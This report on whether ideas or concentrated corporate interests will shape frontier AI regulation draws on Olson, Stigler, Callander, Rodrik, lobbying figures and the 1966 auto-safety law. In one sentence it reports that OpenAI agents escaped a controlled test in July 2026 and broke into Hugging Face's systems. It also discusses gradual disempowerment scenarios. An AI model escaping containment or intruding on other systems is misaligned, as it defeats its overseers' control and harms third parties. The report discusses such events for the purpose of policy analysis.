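# Whether human ideas and values can prevail over concentrated interests in governing advanced AI

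## The claim, the interests at stake and what would count as an answer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and governments are deciding what those companies must test and disclose, and what they must not do. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that at least 99 AI bills are before the current United States Congress. The companies and their investors stand to gain or lose a great deal from such rules. Some people think argument, public discussion and shared values can settle the rules even against the firms' wishes, while others think organised money usually wins.

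### Keynes's claim and the opposite view

The best-known statement of the hopeful position comes from economics. John Maynard Keynes ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), his case for government action against unemployment, by asking whether such a programme had any political future. He was sure that people had "vastly exaggerated" the power of vested interests compared with "the gradual encroachment of ideas". He argued that politicians, officials and agitators act on theories they absorbed when young, often without knowing who devised them, so a writer's ideas reach government through the people who later run it.

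Keynes hedged more than the famous sentence suggests. He thought few people take up a new theory after the age of twenty-five or thirty, so ideas take effect only after an interval. If that interval is about a generation, his claim could hold for AI and new ideas could still come too late to influence the models that companies build this decade. He also thought wrong ideas are as powerful as right ones. He declined to say, in that book, whether the interests his programme would thwart were stronger than those it would serve. His prediction was confident, but he offered no test of it.

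Most economists who model politics start from interests rather than ideas. Equitable Growth's *Ideas and Interests Are Dangerous for Good and Ill* (2014) reprints a summary by the economist Dani Rodrik, who describes the prevailing theories as ones in which elites and lobbies get their way at the public's expense. Mancur Olson and George Stigler wrote the classic versions. On AI, the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for while ordinary people's views go unheard. The Center campaigns for limits on political money, so one would expect it to take this view.

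Ericson, Carli and colleagues go further in *AI Policy for Whom?*, writing from an openly anti-capitalist position. They argue that business interests shape how officials think about AI as well as what they decide. One example is the slogan that regulation stifles innovation. Another is the habit of protecting people by asking each one for consent, which treats a shared harm as a private choice. If they are right, "ideas against interests" is a misleading way to frame the contest, because some of the ideas come from those interests. A regulator who sincerely believes the slogan can then serve business interests without being lobbied.

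### The terms

A **concentrated interest** is a small group whose members each gain or lose a great deal from a decision, while a **diffuse interest** is a large group whose members each gain or lose little. Suppose a town caps taxi permits at 100, and the cap adds $20 a year to the fares of each of 100,000 riders. Together the riders lose $2 million a year, and each permit-holder gains $20,000. The permit-holders will all come to the council meeting about the cap, but hardly any riders will, because each has only $20 a year at stake.

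Frontier AI fits this picture imperfectly. On most questions of regulation, the public's interest is diffuse, and each person has only a small stake. A catastrophe, however, would threaten each person's life. Even so, any one person has little reason to spend time on the danger, because it is uncertain and shared by everyone.

**Ideas** are beliefs about what is worth wanting, how the world works and what can be done. Values are the first kind. The case for banning smoking in restaurants relied on all three: waiters should not have to breathe other people's smoke, the smoke causes disease, and customers would obey a ban. Someone could accept the value and still oppose the ban because they doubted one of the other two beliefs.

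**Deliberation** is discussion in which people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they judge, as a jury does. People who deliberate may reach different answers from people polled on a subject they had not thought about before.

### Who has the concentrated interest

The concentrated interests include, first, the developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns. They also include the firms that supply chips and computing, above all the chip designer Nvidia and cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google, and venture capital firms, among which the Campaign Legal Center names Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia as major players. The Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts Nvidia's at about $6 trillion, up from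 $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023.

Governments belong on the list of interests too. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites an OpenAI lobbyist who described the United States government to the Financial Times as a huge potential customer and a public validator of new technology. In June 2026 the same government also moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A government that both buys and regulates AI has mixed motives, which complicates any account in which the state simply represents the public.

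These companies also lobby the federal government. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying from January to June 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of those companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter. Four years ago, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. The $41.8 million also covers subjects besides AI, such as children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI work alone in 2025, from clients of every kind.

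POGO puts the lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026. Infobae adds up the companies' own filings and gets $5.79 million, a gap it attributes to the firms' different accounting methods. Either sum is less than a millionth of the three companies' combined value, so they could afford to spend far more. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense does not establish that any public decision changed, and that a bill's name in a filing does not show whether the company supported it.

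The companies also want different things. POGO notes that some favour more oversight. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying has been as much about winning government support as about deterring regulation. A company can therefore lose a fight over safety tests and still gain government support in the same year.

### The ideas on the other side

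Critics of the industry appeal to several values that sometimes conflict. One is safety from catastrophe, the view that no company should run a risk of mass death on everyone else's behalf. That worry became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another is democratic control, the view that people affected by AI should have a say in how companies build and use it. In *Political Economy of AI Essay Collection*, Pascal introduces essays from a Harvard conference that propose ways to achieve this, including community organising and cooperatives that would own data or computing. A third is fair distribution. Ericson and colleagues want redistributive justice at the centre of AI policy, and one of the Harvard essays argues that American health insurers use AI to raise revenue when they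 could use it to improve care.

A rule can serve one of these values and hurt another. Licences that allowed only a few closely inspected firms to train the largest models might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they would also protect those firms from competition. Cooperative ownership would spread control but might make inspection harder. Anyone judging whether ideas prevailed therefore has to specify which idea.

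The companies and their critics also both have interests as well as values. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve audience in 2025 that government had to embrace AI because it would do everything better. He may well believe this, but his company would also profit if officials believed it, and nobody can tell from the remark alone which matters more. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which campaigns for stricter rules, told POGO that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. He overstated this. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter article and not a strong source, reports that the campaign for tougher rules has its own donors and its own problem with transparency. This report later gives the sums that each side put into the 2026 elections.

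### Four checks

People often credit an idea for a law that has other explanations. The four checks below are meant to catch the most common of those explanations. They are this report's own test, not a standard one in political science.

1. *The best-organised interest opposed the rule.* If the industry wanted the rule, its passage says nothing about the power of ideas against interests. Large firms sometimes welcome regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford.
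2. *The rule binds, and someone enforces it.* A pledge costs little. On 29 September 2026 executives of six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among them, agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the pact morally binding. It fails this check.
3. *No rival organised interest explains the rule.* If record companies won a law that made AI developers pay for music, one industry would have beaten another.
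4. *The rule lasted.* An industry can wait until voters lose interest and then have the rule weakened.

The test errs towards strictness because it excludes cases in which an idea changed what the industry wanted, so that opposition never formed. Those may be the cases in which the idea had the most influence. Passing all four checks also doesn't prove that the idea caused the outcome, since a scandal or a change of government might have caused it instead. No AI law is old enough to provide much evidence on the fourth check.

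### The checks at work: car safety in 1966

Road accidents killed about 49,000 people in the United States in 1965. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) recounts that the federal government left vehicle safety to the states, which had accepted the carmakers' claim that drivers and roads caused accidents. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that claim in a magazine article in 1959 and in a book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in November 1965. He argued that a crash has a second stage, in which the car's interior injures the people inside, and that engineers can do something about those injuries, whereas nobody can make drivers behave perfectly. He also appealed to the value that a civilised society should protect even careless drivers.

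The argument had little effect for years, until it got more attention. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965 and called Nader to testify in February 1966. The next day, two men who were following Nader asked a guard in a Senate building where he had gone. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, reports that General Motors had hired private investigators to find material that would discredit him. When the subcommittee's chief counsel heard about the two men, he told Ribicoff that a strong safety bill had just passed. No bill had passed yet, but the head of General Motors apologised at a televised hearing, the book became a bestseller, and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 365 to 0.

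The case passes the test of whether the best-organised interest opposed the law. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress records that General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors all resisted at first. By the end their opposition had softened, and a Ford vice-president who had spoken for the manufacturers called the bill "constructive legislation", though the trade paper *Automotive News* ran a headline saying that the law stripped the industry of freedom. The unanimous votes suggest that the carmakers had given up the main fight before the roll call.

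The law bound car manufacturers by banning the sale of cars that fell short of federal standards, letting federal agents inspect factories, requiring manufacturers to tell buyers about defects, and authorising fines. Shoulder belts, dual brakes and collapsible steering columns followed.

The third check is the hardest to settle. Insurers pay for crashes and might have wanted safer cars, but Nader accused them of joining the carmakers in financing the safety groups that blamed drivers. If he was right, insurers are unlikely to have been the hidden force behind the bill, but the accusation is his own. General Motors said it investigated Nader to find out whether he was working for a different interest, the people suing over its Corvair. Weingroff reports no evidence that he was. General Motors paid Nader $425,000 in 1970 to settle his lawsuit over the investigation, without admitting wrongdoing.

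The law lasted, and the agency it created is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Carmakers kept fighting particular standards, and the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* quotes Lee Iacocca, later the head of Chrysler, telling President Nixon that shoulder harnesses were a waste of money. The Levin Center cites an estimate from the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, that the 1966 reforms had saved more than 3.5 million lives by 2014, though roads and emergency medicine also improved over those years.

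The case passes, with some doubt about the third check, but two of its features may not carry over to AI. The publicity came largely from General Motors' blunder, and campaigners cannot count on an opponent to make one. The deaths had also already happened, in numbers that anyone could look up, whereas people who fear an AI catastrophe want a rule in place before anyone dies.

### What each kind of evidence can show

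Theory can explain why a small group with much to lose might beat a large one, and when it might not, but not how often either happens. Statistical studies can estimate this by comparing hundreds of decisions with what different groups wanted, but they have trouble separating influence from coincidence and they omit proposals that never reached a vote. Historical cases, such as the abolition of British slavery and the control of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, show a conflict from start to finish and whether the rule lasted. Historians tend to choose dramatic cases, though, and lessons from an industry of 1830 or 1987 may not apply to the AI industry.

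Experiments give the strongest evidence about cause. Researchers randomly assign people to hear evidence or arguments, then measure whether their views change. But these experiments leave out lobbyists, and changing people's views is far from passing a law. Actual law-making on AI involves both lobbyists and the technology in question, but the laws are at most a few years old. Surveys record what people want, and elections give some sign of whether they want it enough to vote on it. Company conduct is evidence on a narrower question, whether a firm keeps to its stated values when they cost it money. There are few such cases, and outsiders usually learn about them from the company or from people who have left it.

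## Theory of why organised interests usually win

The taxi riders in the earlier example together lost as much as the permit-holders gained, yet most of them stayed away from the council meeting. Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people will not act for an interest they share unless their group is small or they are forced or paid to contribute. Social scientists had long assumed that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it.

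### Olson's argument in numbers

Suppose Congress is considering exempting AI companies from safety rules. The figures in this example are invented. Five firms would share a gain of $10 billion, and 130 million households would lose $100 each, perhaps through fraud that the rules would have prevented. The households would lose $13 billion in total, $3 billion more than the firms would gain. But each firm has $2 billion at stake, compared with $100 for each household.

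Suppose also that every $50 million of campaign spending, by either side, moves the exemption's chance of passing by five percentage points. A firm that paid the whole $50 million would gain, on average, 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million, so it would profit even if the other four firms paid nothing. A household that gave $20 to the opposing campaign would lower the chance of passage by two millionths of a percentage point, for an expected saving of 0.0002 cents.

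The households could afford to fight back if they all paid. About 39 cents from each would raise $50 million and save each of them $5 on average. But if the others pay, any one household saves its $5 whether or not it pays, so it does best by not paying. Economists call this free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate although all would do better if all cooperated.

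Olson stressed that his result holds even when everyone in the group agrees on the goal and how to reach it, so a poll showing that 90% of Americans opposed the exemption would not refute him. A much larger stake would not solve the problem either, at least on these figures. If each household valued avoiding an AI catastrophe at $1 million instead of $100, its $20 would still buy only two cents' worth of protection.

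Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), describes how the incentive to bargain changes as a group grows. Two identical firms each get half the benefit of any lobbying they do, and each notices what the other does, so they can bargain. With ten members each gets a tenth, and with a million each gets a millionth and nobody has a reason to bargain with anyone. Even small groups usually spend less on lobbying than would be best for the group. In a group of five identical firms, for example, each ignores the four-fifths of the benefit that goes to its rivals. The member with the most at stake also tends to pay while the others benefit for free, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A start-up, for instance, could benefit from a lenient rule that Nvidia had paid to lobby for.

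Olson argued that some large groups manage to organise because they have **selective incentives**, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of the job, American farm organisations have deducted dues from farmers' cooperative rebates, and doctors' associations offer referrals and insurance. He gave consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed as examples of groups that stay unorganised because they lack such incentives, and noted that the unemployed have no workplace to picket. By the same reasoning, a union could bargain over how an employer uses AI, but a graduate who can't get hired because of AI would have no union to join.

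### Stigler: why an industry may want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and enforced prices.

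Stigler used oil to explain why industries often prefer rules to cash. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, while refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy attracts new refiners, who then share it, whereas the quotas went to existing refiners. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The federal board that licensed airlines had not allowed one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. If he was right, established AI developers might value a licensing scheme for large models more than an equivalent cash subsidy.

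Stigler wrote that an industry obtains such favours by giving a political party the votes and resources it needs. The resources include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Voters allow this exchange because they cannot vote on each issue separately. They choose a representative who decides on hundreds of subjects, most of which affect any one voter only slightly, so learning about each is not worth the effort. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, and few voters will know enough to support him for refusing.

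Stigler's theory allows that industries do not always get what they want. In his account, politicians listen to small firms as well as large ones, and the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input while the largest got 3.8%. Organised opponents also matter. In a comparison of professions, members of the licensed ones were less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to resist the higher pay that licensing brings. Banks, insurers and hospitals buy AI services and could resist a rule that raised the price. Developers who wanted such a rule might then lose to their customers rather than to public argument.

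Stigler wrote more confidently than his evidence justified. He tested whether states licensed eleven occupations earlier where those occupations were larger or more urban. All nine of the statistically significant results pointed the way he predicted, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called them "not robust". He also said that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour. According to ProMarket (2021), he concluded from Olson that compact producers triumph over unorganised consumers, but his own article offered the advantage of concentrated industries only as a plausible conjecture.

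Later economists softened the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. His examples are the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, and the bank rules of 2010. Large firms can afford to comply with both more easily than small ones. The phrase "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, also came later. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on Stigler's article that he never used it there.

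### Callander: regulating AI as a race

Setting good rules before an industry becomes powerful may work for an established technology, but Steven Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that it fails for AI because nobody yet knows what the good rules are. He assumes that policymakers learn about harms mostly by watching people use the technology. The industry therefore has to grow before they can learn, and as it grows it gains the political power to stop them from acting on what they have learned.

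Callander gives no equations, but invented numbers can illustrate the race. Suppose the industry's political power starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the regulator can overrule any industry whose power is 10 or less. After three years the industry's power is 8, so a regulator that has found the right rule can impose it. After four years its power is 16, and the regulator can no longer impose the right rule, even if it knows what that rule is.

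A regulator twice as strong, able to overrule a power of 20 instead of 10, would gain one more year. Slowing the industry so that it doubles every two years would double the time available, but a regulator that learns only from the industry's growth would also learn at half the speed. If a harm becomes visible only when the industry's power reaches 16, a regulator that can overrule only a power of 10 would lose at any speed of growth. To win, it would need more power or some way of learning that does not depend on growth, such as testing models before release. Callander thinks such learning is limited in practice. A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone write malicious code, but not what five years of its use will do to a labour market.

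The starting value of 1 for the industry's power is probably too low, because Google and Microsoft had lobbyists and allies in Congress long before they sold AI models. If the industry's power starts at 8 and doubles every year, the regulator has about four months.

Political power, on Callander's account, comes from four sources:

- *Numbers*: how many voters work for the industry, its suppliers and its customers.
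- *Message*: how much sympathy the public has for it.
- *Money*: what it can spend on campaigns and lobbying.
- *Coverage*: whether its voters live in places that matter under the electoral rules.

An industry can therefore be very valuable without being equally powerful. A developer worth $1 trillion, with few employees and an unpopular product, would have money but few other sources of influence, though data centres in many congressional districts might give it some influence with the legislators there. Money alone can still have a considerable effect. Callander calls the cryptocurrency industry an alarming example, because it used the market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

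He also expects politics to affect the technology. The first firms to succeed in the market are also the first to gain influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. A newcomer with a different design then risks having its product shut out, so it imitates the leaders. The first approach stays in place and nobody explores the alternatives. Such **lock-in** can also arise because firms become skilled at a method they have used for years. That kind at least has benefits, but Callander sees none in lock-in through lobbying. Lock-in through lobbying could also matter for safety if a later approach turned out to be easier to inspect or control.

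Callander proposes two remedies. The first is to give an independent agency, preferably a new one, authority over AI early, to keep market power from turning into political power. Opponents would then need a supermajority in the United States Senate to pass a law weakening the agency. Callander suggests that finance would look different had Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. A smaller version of this remedy would assign AI to one existing agency, so that companies could not seek out a more lenient one.

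Callander concedes that the industry might capture such an agency. Opponents could also use the supermajority rule to prevent the agency's creation. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator on both practical and political-economy grounds. He proposes that government authorise several competing private overseers. Developers that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Competition might keep the overseers efficient, but developers would have a reason to choose a lenient one, and Ball includes safeguards against that.

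Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to early action. He argues that new technologies, from the printing press to chatbots, provoke fear and then hasty laws that entrench the leading firms. Like Callander, he relies on Olson, but he thinks existing law on fraud and injury can deal with most harms as courts apply it to new cases. Callander thinks there is a period when the industry is weak enough for lawmakers to write good rules, while Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape even the first rules. The early strength of the AI companies supports Dickinson on that point, but it does not show that courts can handle a harm too large for any company to pay for.

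Callander's second remedy is to limit the form of market power rather than its amount. Regulators could keep the firms with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message, for example by keeping model makers apart from application makers. Competition might then split the industry politically, and rival lobbyists would tell policymakers things that a united industry would hide. But Google already makes models, sells computing power and runs applications, so separation would mean fighting the firms whose power the remedy is meant to limit. Competitors can also unite against a rule that hurts them all, and Olson's logic suggests that five firms would find this easy. Callander's hope that competition would reveal more information is also in tension with his earlier work with H. Li, which he cites, where more competition made it harder for policymakers to learn what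 firms know about harms.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Olson, Stigler and Callander all assume that politicians still need votes and that the public could win if it organised. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if governments needed people less. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the police. These needs have pushed even undemocratic governments to build schools and extend rights. If AI did most of the work, much of that pressure would disappear, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

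Their example is the **rentier state**, a government that gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. It can ignore much of the public while using its money to keep the elite and the army loyal. They suggest that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would be similar.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood that shows how the change could affect public finance. The most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of national income, is

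(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. Workers now receive about 60% of American income, so α is 0.4. If ε is 0.5, an invented value, the maximum is about 46% of national income. If the workers' share fell to 10%, the maximum would be under 10%.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think redistribution removes the danger. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people might live well, but they would rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Irwin and colleagues want their proposed tax passed before governments lose the incentive to look after people. That might secure the money, but a later government could repeal the tax or attach conditions to the payments.

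Oil states are better evidence that oil money can help an unelected government avoid elections than that it can end an old democracy. Many had no established democracy when the oil money arrived, while Norway had one and has remained democratic. Kulveit and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not a statistical test. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of oil states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That does not describe the two Gulf states well, and it misses the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which rulers buy loyalty by sharing some of the wealth.

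AI also differs from oil in who owns it. An oil state usually controls the oil under its soil, but a country may use AI that foreigners own. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) contrasts the United States, where providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are based, with Britain, where the profits would leave the country as licence fees. Britain's government would then have less labour income to tax and no easy way to tax the profits, so it might become poor rather than independent of its citizens. In another respect, the comparison with oil understates the risk. Rulers of oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and police, and those people can refuse orders, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could take over much of that work.

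Two published replies question the prediction. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedies are political, because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners offer some support for this, since they do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. But pensioners live in states that still need other people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while losing their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while governments still needed many human workers, citizens would keep much of their leverage.

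### What the models leave out

Sometimes the large, unorganised group wins, as it did on car safety in 1966. Stigler noted that politicians would be more responsive if information were easier to get, which suggests one explanation. The televised row between General Motors and Ralph Nader taught viewers about car safety without any effort on their part. In Callander's account, politicians respond to people whose vote depends on an issue. A scandal can create many such voters in a month, without any of them joining an organisation.

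Politicians can also organise on a group's behalf. Stigler acknowledged that for a very large group, such as farmers, a political party may take the lead in providing favourable laws. An ambitious senator can gain from championing a cause whose supporters have never met, as Ribicoff perhaps did.

Olson thought that groups of altruists were possible but usually of no practical importance, and he noted in a footnote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups. That exception could cover many campaigners against AI catastrophe. In the invented example, a $20 gift saved the giver 0.0002 cents on average, but saved all 130 million households a total of $260. Someone who cared about strangers' losses as much as their own would give the $20, and a few wealthy donors who felt that way could fund a campaign without asking millions of households to contribute.

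These theories cannot show how often such exceptions happen, which is a question for the statistical studies. They also start from what people want without explaining how they came to want it. Stigler mentions the emancipation of slaves once, as an act of moral virtue that a rival view of politics lumps together with petty corruption. His own account of votes and resources does not explain why people who owned no slaves and had no money at stake came to demand emancipation. Rodrik starts from this gap when he objects to the interest-based theories that people's ideas help determine what they take their interests to be.

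## Theory of how ideas can change a political outcome

Rodrik accepts that any useful account of politics has to include organised interests. But in a 2014 article, he disputed that an economist who knows what a company or a politician stands to gain can work out what they will do. People pursue an interest only after they have decided what they want, how the world works and what they could do about it, and Rodrik argued that all three decisions depend on ideas.

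### Where ideas enter the calculation

Economists often describe a political actor, such as a lobby, a voter or a dictator, as someone solving a problem. Rodrik wrote the general form of that problem in one line:

choose a to maximise U(αc, ·) subject to φ(a, c; θ) ≤ 0 and α = g(a, c; θ)

- a is the set of actions the actor takes, such as votes, campaign contributions or repression.
- c is the economy's total private consumption.
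- α is the share of that total which the actor manages to take. It has nothing to do with the α in the tax formula above, which was the share of income going to owners of capital.
- U is how much the actor values the result. The dot stands for anything else the actor cares about besides αc.
- φ is the economic part of the problem. It determines which combinations of actions and consumption are possible.
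- g is the political part. It determines how large a share the actor's actions will win.
- θ stands for facts that the actor cannot change, such as the amount of farmland.

Ideas about identity shape the utility function, U. People need a view of who they are before they can say what is good for them, and they may value other things besides money. Rodrik borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who suggested that seventeenth-century French nobles may have wanted honour and glory as much as wealth. The head of an AI company might likewise care more about being first, or about a reputation for caution, than about next year's profit.

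Ideas about how the world works enter through φ and g, because actors can only use the versions of them that they believe. Suppose a safety-testing rule would cost an AI company $1 billion and would prevent an accident that would cost it $20 billion. If its managers put the chance of the accident at 2%, they expect the rule to save $400 million, and they oppose it. If they put the chance at 10%, they expect it to save $2 billion, and they support it. The company's financial interest is the same in both cases. Rodrik gives the example of governments of poor countries in the 1950s and 1960s, which planned their economies in the belief that people hardly respond to prices. Policy began to move towards markets as researchers showed that the poor respond to prices as much as the rich do.

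Finally, ideas determine the list of available actions, a. Politicians can add to this list by inventing a new tax, alliance or bargain. Rodrik gave most of his attention to this channel because he thought other economists had neglected it.

### Reforms that leave the powerful whole

Governments often refuse policies that would make their countries richer. Economists usually explain this by saying either that the government has no good way to compensate the people who would lose, or that rulers fear growth will create rivals who replace them. Rodrik thinks both explanations underestimate rulers' imagination.

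He calls the limit on those in power the **political transformation frontier**, meaning the best economic outcomes they can reach once they allow for the effect on their own power. In an invented example, rulers collect 20 when everyone else's income is 100. They collect 30 when it is 150, because a richer country yields more, but only 25 when it is 200, because prosperous townspeople have begun to organise against them. The rulers therefore stop at 150, although the economy could produce more.

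A **policy innovation** is a new rule or bargain that makes a politically blocked reform possible. If an adviser finds a way to reach 200 that keeps the rulers in office and gives them 35, they will choose it. The innovation moves the frontier outward, much as a new machine raises what a factory can produce, without taking any power from the rulers.

China's grain reform is the clearest of Rodrik's cases. In the 1970s Chinese farmers had to deliver fixed quantities of grain to the state at low fixed prices. The system gave the state revenue and city workers cheap rations, so a free market in grain would have hurt both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a household must deliver 100 kilograms at 1 yuan each. The state resells the grain to city workers at 1.20 yuan a kilogram and earns 20 yuan. Grain would sell for 2 yuan a kilogram on a free market, so the workers save 80 yuan. The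 household could grow another 30 kilograms at a cost of 1.50 yuan each, but it has no reason to while the state pays 1 yuan.

If the government abolished the deliveries, the household would grow the extra grain and sell all 130 kilograms at 2 yuan. It would gain 100 yuan on the old grain and 15 on the new, while the state and the workers would lose 100 between them. From the late 1970s, China instead kept the planned deliveries at the state's price but let farmers sell anything beyond them at whatever price buyers would pay. In the example, the household grows the extra 30 kilograms and gains 15 yuan, and nobody loses.

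| Change from the old system, in yuan | Farmers | State | City workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries abolished | +115 | −20 | −80 | +15 |
| Two tracks, deliveries enforced | +15 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| Two tracks, half the deliveries evaded | +65 | −10 | −40 | +15 |

The total gain is the same each time because the household receives 2 yuan for each additional kilogram it grows. The delivery works like a fixed tax that the household cannot reduce by growing less. *Reform Without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland 1997) describes the two-track system as a hidden payment to the people who would otherwise have lost, and stresses that it depends on the state enforcing the old plan. Enforcement matters because, as the last row of the table shows, a farmer who sells quota grain on the market makes an extra yuan per kilogram at the expense of the state and the workers.

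Farmers were already selling grain illegally before planners adopted the scheme, and officials noticed that this enriched the countryside without harming the state as long as farmers met their quotas. The example also simplifies the reform. In 1979 the government raised the price it paid for quota grain by 20% and added a 50% premium for sales above the quota, so the state bore some cost and farmers had more than one reason to grow more.

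Economists have since found limits to the claim that nobody loses. Che and Facchini, in *Dual Track Reforms*, conclude that two-track reform remains appealing only where the government previously controlled both prices and quantities. Otherwise people can profit by shifting their trades over time, which may waste resources or harm some groups. The protection may also be temporary, since in the model of *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System*, state employees can lose when the government later raises the planned price or cuts the planned quantity.

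Two-track pricing protected the losers by preserving their income, but other bargains protect them by making a promise believable. White South Africans had reason to accept majority rule in the early 1990s because sanctions were damaging the economy, but they feared that a new government would tax away their wealth. Rodrik, drawing on work by Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld, argues that the federal design of 1994 reassured them. Provinces would run important public services, and the white minority expected to keep control of at least one province, the Western Cape. If the national government taxed whites heavily, that province could cut services to its black residents. This grim guarantee helped make a democratic transition possible.

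Many smaller reforms have the same structure. Rodrik recounts that the United States Congress agreed to auction radio frequencies only after the plan gave special rights to small businesses, women and minorities, which let legislators claim benefits for particular groups. Ball proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which developers accept private oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits. California's second AI safety bill, which was narrower than the one the governor had vetoed, may be another example.

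Broader evidence on compensation is consistent with Rodrik's account but does not test it directly. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) covers 3,590 successful and failed attempts to change business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. Richer countries attempted more reforms and completed a larger share of them. The paper suggests that they may be better at compensating people who lose from reform, but wealth brings many other advantages that could explain the pattern. Reforms that changed technology succeeded more often than legal or administrative ones, which fits the paper's view that reforms fail when many people can block them.

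A reform that wins over its opponents by benefiting them is a weaker victory for ideas than Keynes had in mind. China's Communist Party, for example, came out of the grain reform richer and stronger. Such a reform often fails the first of the four checks, because the best-organised interest has stopped opposing it by the time it passes. Rodrik would reply that reform usually happens this way, and that the idea still mattered because the same people had refused to change for years. His argument gives campaigners for AI rules more reason to look for terms the companies could accept than to think they could impose a rule the companies still reject.

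A policy innovation may also fail to help the public, because it moves the frontier for the people in power, who choose the point on it that suits them best. Suppose that AI companies and Congress agreed on a weak national disclosure law that cancelled stricter state laws. The companies would save money, members of Congress could say they had acted, and the public would have less protection than before. Rodrik acknowledges this danger and gives as one example an elite that persuades everyone else that very low taxes on capital are good for them.

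### Persuading voters

Rodrik's frontier concerns what rulers can devise. In 2018 he and Sharun Mukand published a model of what politicians can get voters to believe, which later became part of *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities* (Ash, Mukand and Rodrik, 2024). In **worldview politics**, a politician tries to change voters' beliefs about what a policy will do. In **identity politics**, the politician tries to change which identity voters have in mind, such as their religion, race or nationality.

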